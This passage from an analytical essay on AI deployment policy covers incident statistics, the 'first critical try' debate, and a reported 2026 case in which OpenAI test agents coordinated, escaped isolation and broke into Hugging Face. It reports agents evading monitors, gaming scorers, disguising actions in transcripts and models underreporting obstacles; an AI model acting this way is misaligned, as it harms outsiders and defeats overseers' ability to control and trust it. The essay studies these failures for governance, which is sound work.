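These results are accurate enough for a developer to recognise that a pilot without incidents is misleading, but not to certify that a rare harm will stay below a limit. The larger set in the tests was at most a thousand times the size of the sample, while a real service may handle billions of requests. The sample and the larger set came from the same source, so the tests did not cover attackers who change their methods after a refusal. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method during deployment, by tracking the highest p so far and forecasting how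 much longer the service can run at low risk.

### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when a safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to delete a customer's data. Near misses are usually far more common than the harms they precede, so a developer can estimate their rate from much less use. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-related AI components, lists near misses, along with tests and field data, as evidence for explicit levels of confidence in safety.

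Counting near misses doesn't by itself tighten the rule of three. Suppose an agent tries to delete data 40 times in a million sessions, and the safeguard blocks every attempt. By the rule of three, the safeguard's failure rate could be as high as 3/40. The bound on successful deletions is then

(40 / 1,000,000) × (3 / 40) = 3 / 1,000,000

which is the same as if nobody had recorded the attempts.

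The near misses become valuable when the developer tests the safeguard separately. If the safeguard blocks 10,000 simulated deletions without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/10,000, and the bound falls to about one successful deletion in 80 million sessions. This bound assumes that the simulated attempts are as hard to block as the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn about a similar assumption in systems that use two independently written programs as backups for each other. An input that defeats one program is likely to be difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a strange request that leads an agent to attempt a deletion may also be hard for the safeguard to handle.

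A developer can also go wrong by assuming a fixed ratio between minor events and serious ones, as Waymo's figures show. In the human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The prediction was too pessimistic here, but for another system it could be too optimistic.

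Near misses are most useful for showing how a harm could happen while there is still time to prevent it. OpenAI's long-horizon model issued a command to stop every process it could, but the command timed out. The company learned from this about a specific danger that months without incidents might never have revealed. It could use that information only because someone had recorded a harmless event, so developers should log blocked and failed actions as carefully as successful ones.

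## Errors that cannot be undone, and lessons for more capable systems

Governing by trial and error assumes that people can survive an error and correct it, and that what they learn from one system holds for the next. Both assumptions are reasonable for a filter on dose questions, but some researchers expect both to fail for AI systems much more capable than today's.

Experience is a poor test of the first assumption, because an error that nobody survived would leave no one to record it. If each new generation of a technology carried a 1% chance of irrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through twenty generations without one would be about 82%. In that case, the record would contain only errors that people had managed to correct.

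### Whether the next system resembles this one

OpenAI defended the second assumption in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person) to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, today's systems would mainly be useful for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI gives this as its reason for withholding GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes developers make each one safe by learning from the one before. It therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

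Steady progress in usefulness is not enough for the argument to hold, because a danger can still appear abruptly. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If three successive models have success rates of 50%, 80% and 95% on each step, their chances of completing the task are 0.1%, 11% and 60%. Observing the first model in use would reveal almost nothing about the danger of the third.

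OpenAI partly concedes this. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems and training methods. It also accepts that a future model may be too risky to release widely. It might then offer the model only to trusted users, or release only tools that the model developed.

Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor, and that OpenAI's next systems might differ greatly from its last (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for current models but expects safeguards that worked before to fail against some later ones. He thinks this will probably happen just as failures become more dangerous, because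 greater ability causes both. He considers the method worthwhile only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account of GPT-2. He had taken part in the discussions about its release and said that nobody had been cautious because they expected a sudden jump. He called the model's staged release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

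Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and that a developer without such evidence should keep releasing. The post contains no such rule, and says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. But Brundage was right to object to the example, because a precaution can be sensible and still turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing harm a hundred times as bad as a delay, and the delay would prevent it. On average, delaying prevents five times as much harm as it causes. Yet 19 times out of 20 the model would have caused no such harm anyway, and the developer would look foolish for delaying.

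The burden of proof matters more when evidence is scarce, as it was for misuse of GPT-2 and is for most rare harms. A developer that requires proof of danger before it stops can treat weak evidence as permission to continue, whereas requiring proof of safety would make it wait.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, made the opposing case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people have to align AI (make it pursue what they intend) correctly on the "first critical try", the first time a system is intelligent enough that a failure would kill everyone. He expects that ordinary science could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. To show how retries help, he notes that researchers used the sigmoid function in neural networks for decades before they found and adopted a better one. He expects that people will face the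 first critical try with methods that still need this kind of improvement.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, his colleague Nate Soares makes the narrower claim that at least some parts of a system's design will depend on a theory of how minds work, and that this theory will have to succeed on the first high-stakes attempt in the real world.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what the phrase requires in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He ties it to the moment, if there is one, when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. This could happen in four ways:

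- One system could take over on its own.
- Several systems could take over by coordinating.
- Many systems could seek power at about the same time and disempower humans without coordinating.
- Many systems could do so over a longer period, also without coordinating.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system can ever take over alone. If they succeed, that kind of first critical try would never come. The other kinds are harder to avoid if people also want superhuman agents working throughout the economy.

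Carlsmith also argues that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system that attempts to take over. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real attempt to justify confidence. He thinks a core part of the worry is that nobody can practise this way with AI.

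Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives reasons for that worry in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). A system that passes its tests may have learned only to avoid getting caught misbehaving. It may also behave differently once it has power. And studying weak systems may miss features that matter in more capable ones, just as testing a medicine only on mice misses some that matter in people.

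Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks researchers can learn useful things before then by producing small versions of a failure and testing remedies on them. He concedes that nothing forces anyone to solve the problem before building a dangerous system, and that researchers have to work out for themselves which small failures resemble the large one. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but has a far smaller effect on the scientific difficulty.

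Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that some errors would leave no chance to try again. They disagree about whether weak or closely watched systems fail in ways similar enough to powerful or unwatched ones for lessons from one to apply to the other.

A simple calculation shows why this premise matters so much. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or opportunistic, where an opportunistic model misbehaves whenever it can get away with it. An opportunistic model misjudges its chances and visibly misbehaves in a fraction q of tests, while a trustworthy one never does. After n clean tests, the probability that the model is opportunistic is

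(1 − q)ⁿ / [1 + (1 − q)ⁿ]

If q is 1%, 300 clean tests reduce this probability from 50% to about 5%. If q is 0.01%, they reduce it only to 49%. If q is zero, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the developer runs.

In these terms, Christiano expects weaker models to slip often enough for people to catch and study the problem. Yudkowsky expects the slips to stop, or to stop being informative, before the problem is solved. Tests that find no fault can't settle the disagreement, because the developer needs to know q to interpret them. Researchers can train a model to hide a known fault and measure how often their tests expose it, but a fault they planted may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

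### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports parts of both positions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflected their full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give this sequence:

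| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
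| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

OpenAI made the connection partly by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

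Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how to fool the program that scored them.

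Christiano's side can point out that the failure was visible, that people survived it, and that OpenAI found some of its causes. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded a model in training for probing systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. It is now training models to stop safely and report when a task is broken. Unlike closing one route to the internet, this training addresses a general cause of the attack.

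Yudkowsky's side can point out that the early warnings achieved little. The agents had misbehaved openly for weeks, so q in the calculation above was high, but a high q helps only if somebody acts on the warnings. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the message board or understand the significance of what the agents were telling one another. They approved repairs to the weaknesses they knew about, and the agents soon found others.

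The agents were also learning to hide what they did. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent successfully disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale. Wherever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But people read the same transcripts, so a method that fools the scorer could also fool an investigator. This is close to the problem Karnofsky described.

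On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it published its account of the long-horizon model, concluding that iterative deployment had let it find and fix problems before widening access. That was a fair conclusion about a model it had monitored in limited use. But the agents carried out the attack during tests that lacked the same monitoring, so they did harm before deployment, when the company was supposed to be learning safely.

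### Who paid for the lesson

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Hugging Face did much of the work of responding, and its staff worked around the clock. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion itself, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the attack to the police.

Other developers' safeguards made this harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers. The companies behind those filters would not have learned that they had hindered the analysis by counting the attacks they prevented.

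Some of the damage can't be reversed. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories and copied some private data into a public dataset. Even if the public copy is removed, someone may have kept another.

### Whether the usual safeguards would have prevented it

In September, OpenAI said retrospective testing led it to believe that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. The August technical report makes the weaker claim that the safeguards would have detected that it was unsafe. OpenAI bases this on three kinds of safeguard.

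Customers' requests pass through filters that block dangerous hacking tasks, and OpenAI's tests indicate that these filters would have flagged the agents' work. This is believable, but the test was meant to measure what the models could do without filters, so using them would have prevented the attack by blocking the test itself. Related behaviour had also begun in May during ordinary work on a spreadsheet and a protein database, where a hacking filter would have found nothing to block in the assigned task.

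In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers use reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. If that reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. Those seven might have achieved nothing without the others' help. But one agent's discovery was enough to start hundreds of others working on the attack, so the number of attackers is a poor guide to the probability of an attack.

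OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. When given the recorded sessions, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Like shadow running, this test doesn't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal, and OpenAI's long-horizon model had once found a way around such a block.

OpenAI says its newer monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the attack, so it could be expected to detect the same attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the staff on call let the test continue.

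Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims. OpenAI's planned remedies and the claims in its report were outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI is probably right that a customer could not have caused the same attack by running these tests through its ordinary products. There is much weaker evidence that the safeguards would have stopped equally determined agents working on a task the filters allowed. To test that, OpenAI could build a sealed imitation of the internet, including a fake Hugging Face, and randomly assign whole groups of interacting agents to run with or without the safeguards. The experiment would need many groups, because even if ten ran without a breach, a breach rate of about 26% would still be plausible.

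### People who never agreed to take part

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which no other industry could do. But other industries have done it, as the history of DDT shows. Whether an experiment on the public is reckless depends on how it is run.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed sixteen conditions for judging whether an experimental technology is acceptable. He starts from the principles of medical research, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. A new technology may affect too many people to get consent from each, so he instead asks that people know about the experiment, that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and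 that those affected can influence it and withdraw.

Most of his conditions on harm resemble good staged release. The experimenter should have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor, and be able and willing to stop. Applied to the Hugging Face case, the main conditions give a mixed result:

| Condition | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Doubtful, since better isolation could have yielded much of the same knowledge |
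| Containment | Attempted, but it failed |
| Monitoring | Partial; nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning |
| Willingness to stop | Weak, given the response to the June alert |
| People informed and able to withdraw | Not met for Hugging Face |
| Harm reversed or compensated | Only partly reversible |

OpenAI did not intend to experiment on Hugging Face, which affects how much blame OpenAI deserves but makes little difference to whether Hugging Face had a choice. A ChatGPT user who dislikes a new model can at least close their account, but Hugging Face could not withdraw from a test it had never heard of. Hugging Face's users were also exposed, and they had even less say.

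A developer can prepare for harms of this size by setting aside money for outsiders' losses, giving outsiders a contact who can stop a test at any hour, and letting an independent body approve tests whose failure could affect them. Rapid notice would also have helped, because Hugging Face spent days investigating an unknown attacker while OpenAI held records of what the agents had done.

Nobody could reverse the error that Yudkowsky fears, and there might be no one left to compensate. Approval by the developer's customers would not justify the risk, because everyone else would bear it too. Under van de Poel's conditions, a developer that can't rule out such an error should look for another way to get the knowledge, and should not run the experiment on its own authority.

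## Rules for expanding, pausing and reversing, and who can check them

A trial can show how often something goes wrong, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable and how sure to be before more people get the system. A simple rule is to widen access only if

U × N < L

where U is the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents, N is the number of conversations in the next stage, and L is the largest number of incidents the developer will accept in that stage. The opposite rule is to widen access unless harm is proven, which means unless the *lower* bound on the rate, multiplied by N, exceeds L.

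Suppose the next stage will have a million conversations and the limit is 20 serious incidents. These are the decisions after four possible trials:

| Incidents in the trial | Plausible number in the next stage | Widen only if the upper bound is below 20 | Widen unless the lower bound is above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20,000 conversations | 0 to 150 | Wait | Widen |
| 2 in 20,000 | 18 to 315 | Wait | Widen |
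| 3 in 20,000 | 41 to 388 | Wait | Stop |
| 0 in 200,000 | 0 to 15 | Widen | Widen |

Each end of a range is a 95% bound, and the calculation assumes that incidents are independent. After two incidents in 20,000 conversations, the best estimate for the next stage is 100 incidents, five times the limit of 20. A developer that waits for proof of harm would still go ahead, because a total of 18, which is within the limit, is still plausible.

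The cautious rule also delays safe systems. It requires 150,000 conversations without incidents before a stage of one million, which takes seven or eight weeks at 20,000 a week. The developer can shorten the wait by adding a smaller stage in between. A trial of 20,000 conversations without incidents justifies a stage of about 133,000, and if that stage also has no incidents, the combined record justifies the stage of one million. For a catastrophic harm, the incident-free record would have to be impractically long, so the developer needs other evidence.

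### Why the developer should commit in advance

If the upper bound is 25, people who have worked on the model for a year will easily find reasons why a threshold of 30 was always acceptable.

A developer that tests a useless safeguard on ten independent outcome measures, each at the 5% significance level, has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

If a developer promises to widen access after one week without a serious incident but sets no end date, a system can meet that condition by chance. When a system causes three serious incidents a week on average, any given week has only a 5% chance of passing without one, but the chance of at least one such week in half a year is about 73%.

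None of this should prevent an emergency stop. If a developer learns during a trial that its rule was badly designed, it can publish the decision it would have made under the old rule alongside the one it made under the new rule, so that outsiders can see whether the revision changed the decision.

### The two companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for two levels of dangerous capability. Before releasing a model that reaches the High level, the company must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

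The framework is fairly definite about what triggers extra safeguards but vague about which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leaders choose L in the rule above, and can do so after seeing the results. The framework also has no level above Critical, so a much more dangerous successor to a model already at that level would trigger no new requirement. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests perhaps adding a higher level for cybersecurity, since Astra has already reached Critical.

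In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of it dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI had always called the framework a "living document" (as in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it recommends the same approach to governments, urging them to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

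In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The argument for Anthropic's change is that a company that pauses alone loses ground while its rivals build the same thing. This is a serious argument, but it applies to every company in a close race, so if all of them accept it, none will pause. A pledge to pause also matters most when keeping it would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before facing that situation.

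People usually object to revising rules during a trial because a developer can loosen them whenever a model is about to fail. The changes that OpenAI announced in August tightened the rules by adding monitoring and isolation. An outsider can tell whether a revision loosens or tightens a rule only if the developer publishes both versions, and even then a rule without a number is hard to compare with its replacement.

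### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its work several times between August and November 2026:

| Date | Decision | What OpenAI made public | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest run still on hold | New security and monitoring requirements, and their approximate cost | How much evidence of good behaviour would end the hold |
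| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | A system card with its own tests and outside evaluations | A measurable condition for wider access |
| After 20 September | Pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An account of the incident that prompted the pause | How much extra security would be enough |
| 28 September | Withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The kinds of fault it had found | How often they occurred, and the passing mark |
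| 1 October | Resumes training without internet access | Results of attacks on its own defences, on 23 October | What would justify restoring internet access |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | A system card that includes some worse results | Whether the model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause, in August, to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept the largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it published no standard that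 anyone else could use to check a decision to restart the run.

It did publish one precise rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page three teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, soon after the rule was made, a model in training exploited a configuration fault and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI acted roughly two hours later than the rule allowed.

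OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which can halt any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that tasks in which a model acts as an agent need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models are blocked until it recovers. Control Room makes stopping faster only once somebody has decided to stop, so it would hardly have shortened the delay in September if that delay came from people deciding.

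In October, before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that contained them, and a hidden channel for talking to each other. OpenAI used these discoveries to strengthen its defences.

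This is useful evidence, because the attackers were adaptive and the company reported their successes. But "easily" does not rule out a difficult route, and OpenAI published the results three weeks after restarting. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not say what improvements would justify reconnecting the models.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was also less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

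Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI's summary doesn't show whether it is, because it compares the model with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra.

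GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, which make the favourable ones less reassuring.

### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for nearly three weeks

OpenAI made all of those decisions itself, but Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline because of a government order. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the US government placed export controls on it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

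Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It is less clear which of these steps persuaded the government. Anthropic says CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", so it is hard to see why the new classifier would have been decisive. Anthropic doesn't say what condition it had to meet.

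Stopping first and investigating afterwards can be sensible when the harm might be severe. But Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass justifies action. In this case, every user lost the model over a technique that exposed little beyond what weaker models could do. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale would help if governments and companies agreed in advance how to respond to each score.

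### Forecasts and incident reports

Outsiders can check a developer's evidence most easily when the developer makes its commitments before seeing the results. Suppose it publishes a forecast of 10 unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions and promises to roll back the model if the rate exceeds 20. Anyone can later check whether it kept its promise if someone trustworthy can confirm the observed rate. OpenAI has already published forecasts from replay, but it compares them with rates from its own logs and graders.

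Incident reports can provide evidence that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Each organisation can check the notice against its own records. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

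Neither number is a rate, and a company that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't look. A regulator that punished companies based on the count alone would discourage them from searching. It would do better to require companies to report defined events, along with how much the system was used and how it was monitored.

### Assessors inside the company

Independent assessors can see information that the public can't, but developers have usually controlled what these assessors publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

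From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring. Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors and that a count of blocked actions would not have revealed.

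OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors have not verified this.

In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

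| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; a study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
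| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are the clearest about publication. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, because readers will at least know when something is missing.

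Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams, and can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Mowshowitz adds that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step and considers the four organisations good choices.

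Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says auditors negotiated over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three are in a dispute with the company, so they are not neutral, but they know how it deals with outsiders.

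OpenAI says its terms balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. The critics are right that this is not employee-level access. The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, since an assessor could carry valuable methods to a rival. But auditing OpenAI's compliance with its own rules would require records of decisions more than trade secrets, so that concern doesn't explain why nobody will do it.

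Better access would not remove every limit. In their earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The new assessments also could not have informed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came one day after OpenAI announced the agreements. Other outside evaluators did contribute to the system card, and Mowshowitz notes that one of them, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biological capability where OpenAI's own tests had found little change.

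### What waiting costs, and who pays

OpenAI has strong commercial reasons not to delay releases. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces a 20% price cut and repeatedly compares the model with Anthropic's. This does not prove that the release was premature. OpenAI had also withheld one flagship and paused training twice that year, so commercial pressure did not always determine its decisions.

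OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and says that securing its research caused "great cost and delays". Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

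Waiting can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief period to find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. This is a good reason to give vetted defenders early access, but a much weaker one for a general release.

A developer can weigh these costs honestly and still release too soon, because it doesn't bear all the harm. Suppose another month of testing would cost the developer $100 million and its customers $50 million, and would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Waiting would prevent $200 million of expected harm (1% of $20 billion) for $150 million, so it is worth doing. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, waiting would cost it $100 million and save it only $20 million on average, so it has a financial reason to release.

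Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. A public body could take over part of that decision without running every test. It could set a limit on expected harm, including harm to people who aren't customers, and require the developer to show an assessor before release that the model stays within that limit.
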